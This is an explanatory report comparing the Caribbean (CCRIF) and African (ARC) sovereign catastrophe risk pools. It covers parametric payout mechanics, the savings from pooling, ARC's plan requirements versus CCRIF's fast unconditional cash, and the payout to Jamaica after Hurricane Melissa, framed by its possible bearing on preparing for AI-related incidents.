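# Sovereign catastrophe risk pools and preparedness plans: the African and Caribbean experience and its bearing on AI

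## How states pool disaster risk, and why cover might induce them to prepare

A sovereign catastrophe risk pool is an insurer through which several governments jointly buy cover against disasters such as hurricanes, earthquakes and droughts. Its main job is to get cash to a treasury in the first weeks after a disaster, before larger aid and loans arrive. But a pool can also refuse to sell cover or attach conditions to the sale, so it might induce states to prepare for disasters when no one can order them to. This possibility is relevant to AI because no government can make its neighbours plan for a serious AI-related incident, and an offer of cover would leave the decision with them.

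### The two main pools

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF) was set up in response to Hurricane Ivan, which cost Grenada and the Cayman Islands each close to 200% of a year's GDP in 2004. Caribbean heads of government asked the World Bank to help them design a scheme that would pay quickly (CCRIF, 2025), and it opened in 2007. A trust owns it on behalf of the participating governments, and its starting capital came from donors and the governments' membership fees. CCRIF insures against earthquakes, tropical cyclones, heavy rain and now river floods, with separate policies for fisheries and for power and water companies. By its current count, it has 39 members, 23 of them governments, and has made 83 payouts worth $500m. Cover for the 2026/27 policy year rose 14.5% to $1.8bn (Willard, 2026, *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5% to $1.8bn*).

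The African Union founded African Risk Capacity (ARC) in 2012. ARC has two parts, according to *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity* (Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues, 2024), which the British government paid for. An Agency helps member states model and plan for their risks, and a company, ARC Ltd, sells the insurance. The company is a mutual, so any profit builds up capital for the benefit of the states that pay premiums. Britain and Germany lent the company its founding capital interest-free for 20 years, according to the World Bank's *Sovereign Climate and Disaster Risk Pooling* (2017). ARC first covered drought and has since added tropical cyclones, drought on grazing land, and outbreaks and epidemics.

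CCRIF sells its main policies to governments without asking for a plan. Its fisheries policy is a partial exception, because the government draws up the list of people who will receive the money when it buys the cover. Within six months of receiving a payout, a CCRIF member must report how it used the money. ARC, by contrast, requires two plans, which it together calls a "contingency plan". Before ARC will sell it a policy, a state needs an approved Operations Plan, which lists how it could use a payout (the formal proof is a Certificate of Good Standing). Before ARC releases any money, the state must also submit a Final Implementation Plan, which sets out the detailed spending for the disaster at hand.

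ARC's founders borrowed much of the Caribbean design but deliberately departed from it by requiring states to plan how they would use payouts. African Risk Capacity (2011) explains that CCRIF existed to keep public services running, so its payments went into a government's general fund and nobody tracked them after that. African payouts had to reach people who were short of food, and the project team concluded that states would need plans to deliver them. The World Bank later judged that the requirement slows payment somewhat but is critical if help is to reach the most vulnerable. ARC had been selling policies for only about three years at that point, so the judgement is better read as an endorsement of the design than as a finding about results.

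### From a storm to a payment

Both pools sell parametric insurance, which pays according to a measured or modelled event, such as wind speed or rainfall, and not according to assessed damage. A CCRIF hurricane policy works as follows. After a storm, CCRIF takes data on the hazard, here wind speed and storm surge, from outside sources. It runs the data through a model that already contains the country's assets at risk and their vulnerability to wind and water, and the model produces a loss in dollars. CCRIF then compares this modelled loss with three terms that the government chose when it bought the policy:

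- The attachment point is the modelled loss above which the policy starts to pay. It works much like the deductible on a household policy.
- The exhaustion point is the modelled loss at which the payout reaches its maximum.
- The ceding percentage is the share of the loss between those two points that the government has passed to the pool. A higher share costs more.

When the modelled loss falls between the attachment and exhaustion points, the payout is the part of the loss above the attachment point, multiplied by the ceding percentage. Suppose a government chooses an attachment point of $10m, an exhaustion point of $60m and a ceding percentage of 40%. The most it can receive in a year is 40% of $50m, or $20m. If a storm causes a modelled loss of $35m, the government receives 40% of $25m, or $10m. If the modelled loss is $9m, it receives nothing, even if the real damage is far higher.

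Governments usually choose the two points as return periods. An attachment point with a five-year return period is a loss that events exceed about once in five years. The World Bank wrote in 2017 that CCRIF cover generally paid about every ten years, and that ARC designed its drought policies to pay every three to five years. The difference matters for inducing governments to prepare, because finance ministers find it hard to defend paying premiums after several years without a payout.

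The main advantage is speed, since nobody has to inspect the damage. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck Panama on 9 October 2026, and a week later *CCRIF to pay US $17.4m to Panama after M7.7 quake* (Evans, 2026) reported the sum due. *CCRIF SPC to pay US$17.4m to Panama after magnitude 7.7 earthquake* (Hayes, 2026) put CCRIF's total payments to the country, including this one, at about $47m.

ARC's drought model, Africa RiskView, uses rainfall to estimate how many people a drought will affect, and then how much it will cost to help them with food or cash. The "loss" in an ARC drought policy is therefore an estimate of the cost of relief, whereas the loss in a CCRIF policy is an estimate of damage.

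Fast payouts carry basis risk, the chance that the payout does not match the real loss. A state can receive money for a storm that did little harm, or nothing after a real disaster. Malawi is the standard example of a missed payout. Its ARC drought policy at first paid nothing, and the World Bank traced the failure to the type of maize specified in the model when ARC and the government adapted it to the country. Crops differ in how much rain they need and when, so a model with the wrong maize can show a tolerable season while the fields fail. Such mismatches also delay the payouts that are made. For the 16 drought payouts that Ward and colleagues analysed, the median wait from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, and it fell to 68 when they left out the countries with basis risk events.

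### Why pooling makes cover cheaper

Insuring one state is expensive because someone has to hold enough money to cover its worst year. Suppose ten states each have a 5% chance every year of a disaster that costs $20m, and the disasters are independent. Each state's expected loss is $1m a year, or $10m for all ten. But a state on its own needs the full $20m in reserve, because with any less it would fall short one year in twenty. Ten states acting separately therefore tie up $200m.

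A pool needs far less, since the disasters will almost never arrive all at once:

| States struck in a year | Chance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | $0 |
| One | 31.5% | $20m |
| Two | 7.5% | $40m |
| Three | 1.0% | $60m |
| Four or more | 0.1% | $80m or more |

With $60m, the pool can pay every claim in all but about one year in a thousand. By accepting that risk of a shortfall, the states have freed $140m.

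The saving depends on the disasters being independent. If the same event always strikes all ten states, the pool loses nothing in 95% of years and $200m in the other 5%, so it needs the whole $200m and the saving disappears. Pooling does not change expected losses, which are $10m a year in both cases.

Real pools lie between these extremes. Hurricane Ivan alone severely damaged nine Caribbean countries. CCRIF deals with such years by passing part of the risk to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), which can balance Caribbean storms against unrelated risks elsewhere. In the World Bank's account of 2017, CCRIF kept the first $25m of a year's losses and passed on a further $140m.

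Even so, the modelled savings are large. African Risk Capacity (ARC) sold $129m of drought cover to four countries in its first year, and the World Bank put the pool's one-in-250-year loss at $62m, 52% less than that total. The reduction was 65% for a similar programme among Pacific islands. In 2011, ARC's project team had predicted a saving of about 50%, but it took each country's worst case from only 15 years of data, which is thin evidence about rare droughts.

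Each extra member lowers premiums by less as a pool grows. In a World Bank example of cyclone cover for more than 60 provinces of a large Asian country, the first twenty provinces to join brought 80% of the possible reduction in premiums. A pool of twenty therefore has the bargaining power to turn away a state that refuses to plan. A pool of five or six hardly does, since ARC's founders thought they needed at least that many countries to make the pool viable at all.

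### What a premium pays for

A risk-rated premium is based on the buyer's own expected losses. It covers the expected loss, which is $1m a year for each of the ten states, plus the cost of capital (the return that investors or reinsurers want for keeping money ready) and the cost of staff, modelling and administration. The World Bank also counts a separate charge for poor information, because insurers charge more when they are unsure of a risk.

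In the ten-state example, pooling saves each state money only by reducing the capital it has to pay for. If capital costs 6% a year and expenses are ignored, a state insuring alone pays $1m for its expected loss and $1.2m for $20m of capital, or $2.2m in total. In the pool, it still pays $1m for its expected loss, but its share of the capital is $6m, which costs $0.36m, so the total is $1.36m. The state saves $0.84m a year, or 38%.

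The Caribbean pool, CCRIF, reports that its premiums are 35–50% below what members would pay if they approached the reinsurance market individually. Spreading risk accounts for only part of such a discount. When the World Bank analysed possible cover for Honduras and Nicaragua, buying jointly with their neighbours cut the estimated premium by 27%. Adding joint reserves raised the cut to 41%, assuming donors gave $50m of the capital. The World Bank also estimated that the pools' running costs were about 10% of premium income, compared with 30% for ordinary insurers, but donors were paying for some things, such as product development, that ordinary insurers have to pay for themselves.

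The World Bank found that governments are generally unwilling to subsidise each other's premiums, even in regions with strong political ties. A pool therefore has little room to reward a well-prepared member by charging the others more. Money for rewards has to come from the savings on capital, from surpluses or from donors.

### Olson's selective incentive

States may need inducing to prepare even when preparation is in their interest. One explanation comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson attacked the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to further it. Suppose that a regional warning system would cost $10m and be worth $3m to each of ten states. Building it would bring them a combined net gain of $20m, but no state would build it alone, because it would spend $10m to get $3m. They might not share the cost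 either, since each state does best if the other nine pay and it still gets the warnings. That state would be a free rider, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards its cost.

Olson argued that larger groups find it harder to provide a shared good. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to carry the cost themselves, and organising everybody costs more. Large groups will therefore provide too little of a shared good, and very large ones will normally provide none, unless members have a separate, individual reason to contribute. Olson called such a reason a selective incentive, meaning a benefit given only to those who contribute or a punishment imposed only on those who do not. It has to be worth more to a member than that member's share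 of the cost. Punishment is mostly unavailable among sovereign states, so the incentive usually has to be a benefit. Insurance is a natural candidate because a pool can sell it to one state and withhold it from another.

The theory fits disaster pools only in part. Olson called a group "intermediate" when no member gains enough to act alone but the members are few enough to notice who is shirking, and he held that such a group might or might not succeed. The existing pools look like this. Much disaster preparation also benefits only the state that does it. If Malawi stores grain, Malawians eat it. The World Bank attributes weak preparation less to free riding on neighbours than to short political cycles and the expectation that donors will pay after the event, which keeps the losses out of the national budget. An incentive to prepare could still help, but mainly by offsetting short-sightedness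 and the expectation of aid. Olson's argument applies better where one state's preparation protects others, as when a state catches an epidemic early, and containing an AI-related incident could be similar.

The ten-state example gives a rough limit on how much preparation a pool could require in return for cover. A state that would otherwise insure alone saves $0.84m a year in the pool. It should accept a condition that costs it less than this, after subtracting the preparation's benefits at home, and refuse one that costs more. Donors can raise the limit by subsidising part or all of the state's premium. For a state that would otherwise go without insurance, the limit is the value it puts on cover beyond the premium. That may be small, because over the years a state normally pays more in unsubsidised premiums than it receives in payouts.

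### Spending plans, readiness and prevention

States can prepare for disasters in several ways, and a pool that rewards one of them may get little of the others. The narrowest is a plan that covers only the pool's payout and sets out who will receive the money, through which ministry, and how soon.

Readiness to respond involves more than a spending plan, and it is useful whether or not the policy pays out. It includes early warning, trained staff, and lists of poor households with a way of getting cash to them. For example, Ethiopia's government and its donors had designed the Productive Safety Net Programme to expand in a crisis, and it supported 9.6 million people in the 2011 drought. The World Bank gives this as one important reason why the drought did not cause major loss of life in Ethiopia, although it did in Somalia. A government can write a sound spending plan and still lack these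 capacities. Most of the 11 ARC countries that Ward and colleagues reviewed had no social registry, the database a government needs to find its poor households, or had an outdated one.

Prevention, such as stronger buildings, drains or limits on where people may build, reduces the damage itself. An insurer can encourage it through an eligibility condition, a requirement that the buyer must meet before the insurer will sell or pay, rather than through the price. Turkey's national earthquake pool, for example, will not cover a building without valid construction and occupancy permits. But Turkish law makes earthquake insurance compulsory for urban homes, and no such law requires countries to buy cover from a regional pool.

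Spending plans, readiness and prevention affect a parametric premium differently. A spending plan does not change the wind or the modelled loss, so it does not change the risk-rated price. Neither does most readiness, at least under a policy based on damage. Prevention reduces real losses, but it lowers the premium only if the modellers update their data on the country's assets and their vulnerability. Until they do, a state that strengthens its hospitals pays the same premium and keeps the same payout, so it loses nothing by taking care. Ghesquiere and Mahul, in *Sovereign catastrophe risk pools*, hold that pools can encourage governments to reduce risk. Price alone could encourage prevention that the model registers, but a pool that wants spending plans or readiness has to make them a condition of cover, as ARC does with its plans, or find money for a discount that the risk does not justify.

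## The case for requiring an approved plan: African Risk Capacity

African Risk Capacity (ARC) requires governments to have a plan before they can get cover, because its founders expected that a government without one would be slow to spend an early payout. Once the money reaches the treasury, officials still have to choose the districts, buy the grain and find the households that have run out of food. If they start this work only when the money arrives, hungry people may wait almost as long as they would for ordinary aid.

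### Why an early payout can still be late

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the African Risk Capacity Facility* (Clarke and Hill, 2012) makes the argument most fully. Daniel Clarke worked at Oxford University and Ruth Vargas Hill at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI). The World Food Programme commissioned the analysis for the African Union while ARC was still a proposal, but had no editorial control over it.

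In one account of a drought, the rains fail shortly before harvest. Families first eat their stored grain and sell things they can spare, such as goats and jewellery. About three months after harvest, they start to eat less. At about five to eight months, they sell the animals and other assets they need to earn a living, and from about the ninth month more people die. Ordinary emergency aid starts with surveys of crops and households, which take three to four months, followed by an appeal to donors. Cash reaches people seven to eight months after harvest, and food arrives a month later.

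An insurance payout at harvest removes the wait for donors but not the other delays. If the government holds the money until the surveys are finished and then buys food, the food arrives six to seven months after harvest. That is two months sooner than without insurance, but families have already cut meals and begun to sell their animals. For the same reason, Clarke and Hill saw little advantage in paying before harvest unless it also made the aid arrive sooner. Their point is relevant to a newer ARC product for Malawi and Zambia that pays when forecasts predict a drought, which is the subject of the Feinstein International Center's *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*.

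Late aid also costs more to deliver. Niger asked for emergency food in November 2004. The first deliveries, in February 2005, cost $7 per person but did not meet the need. By August, when more food arrived, the cost had risen to $23 per person because people needed processed foods and transport was more expensive.

### What the plan is worth

Clarke and Hill put the cost of late aid at $1,294 for each poor household, which is about 70% of the yearly income they assume. It has three parts:

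- **Children's earnings, $49.** A child under two who goes hungry in a drought loses 14% of lifetime earnings, worth $247 today, and they assume that one household in five has such a child.
- **Household income, $1,082.** Families hit hard by the Ethiopian famine of the mid-1980s had incomes 16% lower nine years later than families hit only moderately.
- **Livestock, $163.** The average household loses half a cow.

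The second number looks like a mistake. At the analysis's 10% interest rate, its figures give a loss of $1,626, while $1,082 results from a 15% rate. Correcting this would raise the cost of late aid to about $1,840 and strengthen the case for sending aid quickly.

They then compared $1m spent on ordinary aid with $1m spent on ARC premiums, for several ways of delivering the payout:

| What the government does with the payout | Months from harvest to delivery | Share of aid reaching the poorest 40% | Extra benefit to the poor per dollar |
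|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, ordinary emergency aid | 7–9 | 43% | – |
| Holds the money, then buys food | 6–7 | 50% | −$0.01 |
| Holds the money, then hands out cash | 4–5 | 50% | $1.28 |
| Buys grain for the national reserve at once | 4–5 | 50% | $1.28 |
| Expands an existing safety net | 3–4 | 56% | $1.55 |
| Funds a scheme that expands by itself, such as guaranteed public work | Immediate for public work | 66% | $1.90 |

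In the safety-net row, for example, ordinary aid costs $400 per household, so $1m helps 2,500 households. Of these, 1,075 are among the poorest, and together they receive $430,000. With insurance, $833,000 of the $1m is paid out, and the rest covers running costs and reinsurance. But 1,167 of the poorest households each get $400 and avoid the $1,294 loss, for a total benefit of $1.98m. That is $1.55m more than ordinary aid gives the poorest, or $1.55 more for each dollar spent.

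Nearly all of the gain comes from speed. If early aid prevented no losses, the best row in the table would show a gain of only $0.12, from better targeting. The result therefore depends on the $1,294, the weakest number in the analysis. It comes from studies of severe droughts in Zimbabwe and Ethiopia in the 1980s. Clarke and Hill assume that late aid, rather than the drought itself, caused the lasting harm, and that early help would save all the livestock. They acknowledged that no careful study had yet measured the benefits of acting early. They also assume that every payout comes in a year of real need, so the table leaves out basis risk.

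ARC's project team took the analysis as support for requiring a plan. In its reply (African Risk Capacity, 2012), the team argued that a payout without contingency planning has no speed advantage, and so no benefit that could outweigh the cost of running the pool.

In the analysis, the government that holds the money and then buys food gains nothing, even though it has a plan with a budget and rules for where the aid should go. The results therefore support requiring a plan only if plans are judged on their content. They do not show whether states would have planned without the requirement.

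Another argument for settling the plan in advance is political. Food aid tends to go where it went before or where it suits politicians, and estimates that Clarke and Hill cite suggest that local selection misses about 40% of the people who should receive it. A government that sets its rules before a drought doesn't yet know which districts will need the money. IFPRI's *Insuring countries against natural disasters*, a policy brief on the same analysis, lists a clear commitment to rules-based spending as the first of its eight lessons.

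ARC made its first payouts in the 2014/15 season, sending more than $26m to Mauritania, Niger and Senegal. African Risk Capacity's *Lessons Learned* (2017) reports that the transfers to Niger and Senegal came early, but the national treasuries held the money and food distribution fell well behind schedule. No drought had been declared when the payouts came, so some officials could not use fast-track purchasing. ARC's auditors advised against paying treasuries and suggested accounts controlled by the agencies doing the work. By ARC's account, most of the aid still arrived no later than traditional aid would have. All three governments had approved plans, so the episode is better evidence for the founders' view that early money can go unused than for their remedy of requiring a plan.

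### Where the $4.40 comes from

ARC often makes its case with a larger figure. Its undated leaflet *The cost of drought in Africa* states that every $1 spent on early intervention through ARC saves $4.40 in spending after a crisis unfolds. News stories such as Global Issues' *The Unbearable Cost of Drought in Africa* (2017) have repeated the figure.

An overview by African Risk Capacity (2015) attributes the number to a further analysis by the Boston Consulting Group, which the leaflet dates to 2012. The number does not come from Clarke and Hill, whose highest figure is $1.90. According to both the overview and the leaflet, ARC's potential benefit compared with traditional emergency appeals was 4.4 times the estimated cost of running it, because of faster responses and risk pooling.

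The 4.4 is a ratio to ARC's running costs, whereas the slogan refers to money spent on early help. The ratio depends heavily on which spending the gain is divided by. In Clarke and Hill's safety-net example, about $167,000 of the $1m in premiums goes on running costs and reinsurance. The gain of $1.55m is therefore $1.55 per dollar of premium, but about $9.30 per dollar of those costs.

"Saves" is misleading too, because the benefit in Clarke and Hill's analysis consists mostly of losses that poor households avoid. A donor would not have that money left over in its aid budget. African Risk Capacity's web page *Food Security & Risk Management* describes the $4.40 as value to households and credits it to "the CBA", the cost-benefit analysis by the Oxford and IFPRI experts, but ARC's own August 2012 summary of that analysis put the value at about two dollars. Since the leaflet does not state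 the consultants' assumptions about delivery, targeting or missed payouts, Clarke and Hill's range of roughly zero to $1.90 is the better guide.

### Why one body certifies and another insures

The ARC Agency, a treaty body of the African Union, approves plans, and a separate company, ARC Ltd, sells the insurance. The Agency's Conference of the Parties, made up of the member states, sets the criteria for a Certificate of Good Standing. Its Governing Board applies the criteria, and its Secretariat issues the certificates and tells ARC Ltd which states hold one. Donor grants pay for the Agency, while ARC Ltd operates on a commercial basis, according to Oxford Policy Management's *Value for money in sovereign drought insurance* (2023). In 2017 the company's members were the states that had bought cover and its founding lenders, Britain and Germany.

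ARC's criteria do not explain why the Agency, rather than the insurer, approves plans, but the arrangement has clear advantages. An insurer has a reason to accept weak plans because it loses a premium whenever it turns a buyer away, whereas the Agency loses no premium by rejecting a plan. Governments may also more readily accept a judgement on how they would treat their own poor from a body of fellow African states than from a company with two European members.

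However, the Agency has reasons to be lenient when it examines plans. It trains the officials who write them, and its strategy for 2016–2020 aimed for $1.5bn of cover across 30 countries.

### From signature to payment

African Risk Capacity's *Criteria for Granting Certificates of Good Standing*, in the version of 2016, sets five conditions. A state must:

1. have signed the treaty that established the Agency;
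2. have a contingency plan for using a payout that the Board has approved (at this stage, only the Operations Plan);
3. have finished reviewing and customising the Africa RiskView model;
4. be up to date with its financial obligations to the Agency;
5. follow its approved plans when it uses a payout, as ARC's Compliance Rules require.

The requirement to sign the treaty is easy to meet. The treaty opened for signature in November 2012, and 32 states had signed by September 2017. It applied provisionally from the start, so a signature was enough to qualify. Under the 2016 text, once ten states have ratified the treaty, the other signatories have two years to ratify it or lose their certificates. The Agency also could not charge membership fees until the tenth ratification, so the fourth condition had little force at first.

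Next, the state sets up a technical working group, usually made up of specialists in disaster management, weather, farming and food security. The group adjusts Africa RiskView to the country's crops and conditions, which ARC's founders expected to take a year. The government then signs a report confirming that the model describes its risk adequately. This sign-off protects both sides, because a wrong setting can lead to a missed payout, as it did in Malawi.

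The same group writes the Operations Plan, and the government submits it to the Secretariat. In 2016 a subcommittee of the Board, called the Peer Review Mechanism, reviewed the plans. By the time of African Risk Capacity's *Contingency Planning*, a guidance note written after 2019, an external Technical Review Committee had taken over the review. The committee sends the Board the plans that meet the minimum standards.

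The Board can approve all of a plan or only some of its activities. A state with a partly approved plan can still receive a certificate, but it may then spend a payout only on the approved activities. The state can resubmit the plan as often as it likes. These rules make the condition easier for a sovereign government to accept, since the Board can reject a bad idea without excluding the state.

A certificate allows a state to buy cover but does not oblige it to. Five states received one in March 2014. Kenya, Mauritania, Niger and Senegal then joined the first pool, but Mozambique did not. Five more states received certificates in May 2015, but only seven states bought cover for 2015/16, so completing a plan was evidently not the only obstacle to buying cover.

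A state must prepare its Final Implementation Plan once a drought payout becomes likely. Under the 2016 criteria, a payout is likely if it is more than 70% certain within 60 to 70 days of the potential payout date, if it is already certain at the end of the sowing period regardless of later rainfall, or if the Agency's Director General declares it likely. Floods and cyclones come without such warning, so for these the state must prepare the plan once the payout is triggered.

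The second plan exists because the first may be up to two years old and may list several possible activities. The Final Implementation Plan specifies which of these to use in the current drought and adds up-to-date detail on who will get help and how the government will monitor it. It can include something new only if the Board agrees the change is justified. ARC Ltd releases the money after the Board approves the plan, and this approval can itself cause delays.

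States must submit a new Operations Plan every two years, and the Board then rechecks the other conditions. The Board can also withdraw a certificate if a state breaks the rules.

### What a plan has to contain

In 2012, African Risk Capacity told prospective members to concentrate on five things in their plans. A plan should deliver aid through the country's existing systems, and show how it would select households and reach them within 120 days of a payout. It should be able to absorb up to $30m, the proposed maximum payout. It should also name the officials involved, trace the flow of money and describe the monitoring, and discuss what could go wrong.

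The 120-day limit for delivering aid runs from ARC's payment, which can come months after harvest. Ward and colleagues found a median wait of 116 days between the end of the season and the payment. If the season ends at about harvest time, a state that then used its full 120 days would deliver aid almost eight months after harvest, about when ordinary cash aid arrives. With the 68-day median for countries without basis risk events, the total is still more than six months. If ARC paid at harvest, aid would arrive within four months, before most of the losses in Clarke and Hill's model.

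Under the later guidance note, the working group first lists the country's disaster laws, agencies and coordinating bodies, then its crop surveys, early-warning systems and other sources of information. It describes past droughts, whom they affected and how the government responded. Africa RiskView then produces four scenarios, with no payout or a small, medium or large one, and estimates the regions and number of people affected in each. For every scenario, the group chooses what to do, who will do it and how to deliver supplies or cash. This last step is the most useful because officials must decide in advance what they would drop if the payout were small.

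Kenya's plan builds on existing institutions. Künzel and Nzioki, in *Advancing African Risk Capacity in Kenya*, a study for the campaign group Germanwatch, explain that the National Drought Management Authority leads the work. Officials from several departments write the Operations Plan with academics and people from outside government. The plan is meant to help the most vulnerable households in the country's dry counties, particularly herders and farmers on marginal land. Kenya also designed its ARC policy to help pay for expanding the Hunger Safety Net Programme in a drought, so it comes close to the safety-net row of Clarke and Hill's table. But Kenya already had a drought authority and a national system of drought planning, so ARC cannot take credit for most of this.

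Most plans have been less ambitious. *Five Years of Regional Risk Pooling* (Kramer, Rusconi and Glauber, 2020) reviewed the plans of the states in the fifth pool and found that they mainly proposed to improve food aid. Clarke and Hill had expected this in the early years, since none of the six countries most likely to join had a nationwide safety net. Kramer and colleagues concluded that ARC's benefits to the poor still exceeded its costs, but by less than $1.90 per dollar. Premiums had also been higher than expected, at $1.35 rather than $1.20 per dollar of expected payout. At that price, the gain from well-run food aid in Clarke and Hill's calculation falls from $1.28 to about $1.09. Kramer and colleagues relied on what the plans promised, including delivery about three to four months after harvest in most cases, and called for data on actual speed and targeting.

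### What the plan leaves alone

An approved plan governs how a state uses its payout but does not reduce the hazard. It also covers only part of the response, because ARC designs its policies to pay only a share of the expected cost, and governments need other money for the rest.

Planning could lead to prevention indirectly. Clarke and Hill noted that officials who plan for a drought may see the value of irrigation or new watering sites, but left such benefits out of their estimates. Kramer and colleagues recommended that states include prevention in the plans, for example by using payouts to promote farming methods that cope better with drought as well as to provide relief.

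## The case for fast cash without a prior plan: the Caribbean facility

The Caribbean pool, CCRIF, aims to pay a government within 14 days of a disaster and, unlike African Risk Capacity (ARC), leaves most decisions about how to use the money to that government. Supporters can argue that a government learns what it needs only after the disaster, that waiting for approval would waste the time insurance saves, and that finance ministers prefer to buy cover they control. There is good evidence that CCRIF pays quickly, but little evidence about how quickly governments use the money.

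### What governments wanted after Hurricane Ivan

After Hurricane Ivan, Caribbean governments wanted cash to keep operating until loans and aid arrived. When a hurricane hits a small island, the government's costs rise and its tax revenue falls in the same week, but it still has to pay nurses, police and road crews. CCRIF, the Caribbean pool, includes the salaries of critical government staff among the proper uses of a payout. It opened with 16 members, according to Nation News (2025), and made its first payouts after an earthquake in November 2007, sending $528,021 to Dominica and $418,976 to Saint Lucia.

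A plan for delivering relief to households makes little sense for money that governments may spend on salaries. CCRIF has since focused on paying out in more situations. In 2017/18 it added a feature that pays a small amount when the modelled loss is just below the attachment point. More recently it added wave damage to its fisheries policy at Barbados's request, as the Jamaica Gleaner's *CCRIF* (2026) reported.

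### Why an approved plan might not help

Needs differ from storm to storm, even in the same country. Saint Lucia received $3.2m after Hurricane Tomas in 2010 and used it to clear silted rivers, reopen roads and stabilise drinking-water plants. After Hurricane Matthew in 2016, it spent $3.8m to help farmers. When Hurricane Irma struck in 2017, Antigua and Barbuda used part of its payout to evacuate people from Barbuda. A plan that allowed all of these uses would decide little in advance, and a narrower plan would need revising after each storm.

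Hurricanes also leave less time for approval than droughts do. ARC's second plan for a cyclone can be written only after the storm has triggered the policy, so writing and approving it can delay the payout. If this took two weeks, it would double the 14 days CCRIF takes to pay.

Tying money to a purpose is difficult too. Suppose a government has budgeted $10m of its own money for road repairs and then receives a $10m payout that an approved plan reserves for roads. It can spend the payout on the roads and move its own $10m elsewhere, so total spending on roads stays the same. The plan changes what the government does only if it requires something the government would not otherwise have paid for.

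Finally, governments already answer to their own parliaments and auditors for how they spend relief money. An outside body that approves plans adds another reviewer, probably with less local knowledge.

These are good objections to plans as a means of control, but they don't answer ARC's main point that officials with a plan will act faster. Food distribution ran late in Niger and Senegal even with approved plans. A government without one could have the same trouble after a hurricane, even if CCRIF paid it within the 14-day target.

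### What CCRIF requires

Unlike ARC, CCRIF does not require contingency plans. At first, it only asked governments how and when they had used a payout, how they had decided on that use, and how many people had benefited. In September 2018, it made reporting compulsory by amending the Participation Agreements, the contracts that countries sign to join. These now set a six-month deadline and a standard format for the reports.

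In slides for a members' workshop, CCRIF (2025) set out what the report must contain. The government gives the percentage of the payout that it spent on each activity, such as repairing public buildings, buying food and medicine, or reducing future risk. It also states who benefited, who made the decisions, and how much it spent within two months, within three to six months, and later. If any money is left, it must say when it will use it. This is the part of the report most like a plan, and the government writes it after receiving the payout.

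The slides also contain a "Negative List" of uses that the Participation Agreements forbid, so CCRIF's payouts are not entirely unconditional. Among other things, a government may not use a payout to build new roads, reclaim land, force households to move, or carry out military construction. One entry refers to the "Borrower/Recipient", which is odd wording for an insurance contract and suggests that the list came from a development lender.

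The World Bank's grants to CCRIF include the same reporting duty. The *Central America and Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Program Multi-Donor Trust Fund Grant Agreement*, signed in July 2021, requires CCRIF to get a report from each country within six months of the insured event and pass it to the Bank within nine. The *Single-Donor Trust Fund Grant Agreement* of July 2023 repeats these terms. If a country doesn't report, CCRIF must tell the Bank immediately and take "the necessary measures" to obtain the report.

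Neither the slides nor the grant agreements' clause on Participation Agreements mentions requiring a country to have a plan before it buys cover or receives money. The clause allows for other terms, so a plan could still be required. But a workshop on members' duties over payouts would probably have covered a rule that decided whether they got their money. The only known exception is the fisheries policy, with its list of recipients.

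### How governments used the money, 2007–2018

Between 2007 and 2018, CCRIF made 41 payouts worth $152m to 13 governments, each within 14 days of the event. Its review of that period found that governments had used 62% of payouts partly or wholly for immediate work after the disaster. Another 3% went into a special recovery fund, and the remaining 35% went to long-term infrastructure, risk reduction, support for sectors such as agriculture, and unallocated contributions to the national budget. Each of these four uses accounted for no more than 14%.

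The figures show only roughly where the money went. CCRIF had too little information from governments to break down the uses by value, so a $216,073 payout to Belize can count as much as a $23.4m payout to Haiti. The six shares add up to 100% even though one payout can have several uses, and the review does not explain how CCRIF divided such payouts among the categories.

CCRIF estimated that its payouts up to 2018 had benefited about 2.5 million people, directly or indirectly. More than half were Haitians who received food and shelter after Hurricane Matthew. In The Bahamas, CCRIF counted 72,000 beneficiaries from a $163,598 clean-up payout, or about $2.30 each. The 2.5 million figure is better read as the number of people living in places that received some help.

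St Kitts and Nevis and Anguilla are the two extremes in the review. St Kitts and Nevis put all its payouts, including $1.1m after heavy rain in 2014 and $2.3m after Irma, into the general budget without identifying what they paid for. An ARC-style plan would have ruled this out. The money may still have kept public services running, as CCRIF intended, but nobody can tell because the government did not record a specific use.

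Anguilla used payouts to set up an emergency warning system, buy weather-monitoring equipment and improve communications at its emergency operations centre. Nobody required it to do so, and the new equipment will be useful whether or not a later storm triggers its policy. But the contrast with other countries is smaller when measured by value, because $6.7m of the $12.0m in payouts to Anguilla that the review lists came after Irma and went on repairing schools, the hospital and other public buildings.

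One government told CCRIF that flood defences paid for with earlier payouts had reduced its damage from Irma, but the review gives no measurement to support this. Still, Anguilla's purchases show that a government that controls the money may choose to prepare for the next disaster, though not that this is common. CCRIF named Anguilla as the only country to have spent payouts on reducing risk by means other than long-term infrastructure.

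### Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with sustained winds of 295 km/h. Three days later, CCRIF announced its largest payout to that point, $70.8m on the government's tropical cyclone policy. It sent $8m of this on 3 November and promised the rest by 13 November (CCRIF 2025). It also announced $21.1m under a separate rainfall policy, bringing the total to $91.9m.

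CCRIF later confirmed that it had made both payouts within 14 days of the event. Its deadline of 13 November was 16 days after landfall, so it may count the 14 days from a date after landfall. Either way, Jamaica had some of the money within a week.

The payout was tiny compared with the damage. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* (2026) put damage and losses at $12.2bn, or 56.7% of the country's 2024 GDP. CCRIF's $91.9m was about 0.75% of those damages and losses. Even $200m, the most that CCRIF offers on a single policy according to its *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026), would have been only 1.6%.

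A fairer comparison is with the cost to the government, since CCRIF does not try to pay for rebuilding a country. Alexander (2026), in *Budget Breakdown 2026*, a study for the Caribbean Policy Research Institute in Kingston, estimated this at J$198bn over two financial years. About half was spending on recovery and half was lost tax revenue. The government covered it roughly as follows:

| Source of money | Amount (J$bn) | Share of the cost |
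|---|---|---|
| Loans from the IMF, IDB and World Bank | 120 | 61% |
| New taxes | 29.4 | 15% |
| Catastrophe bond | 23.7 | 12% |
| CCRIF | 14.5 | 7% |
| Government disaster fund and money moved from other projects | 9 | 5% |

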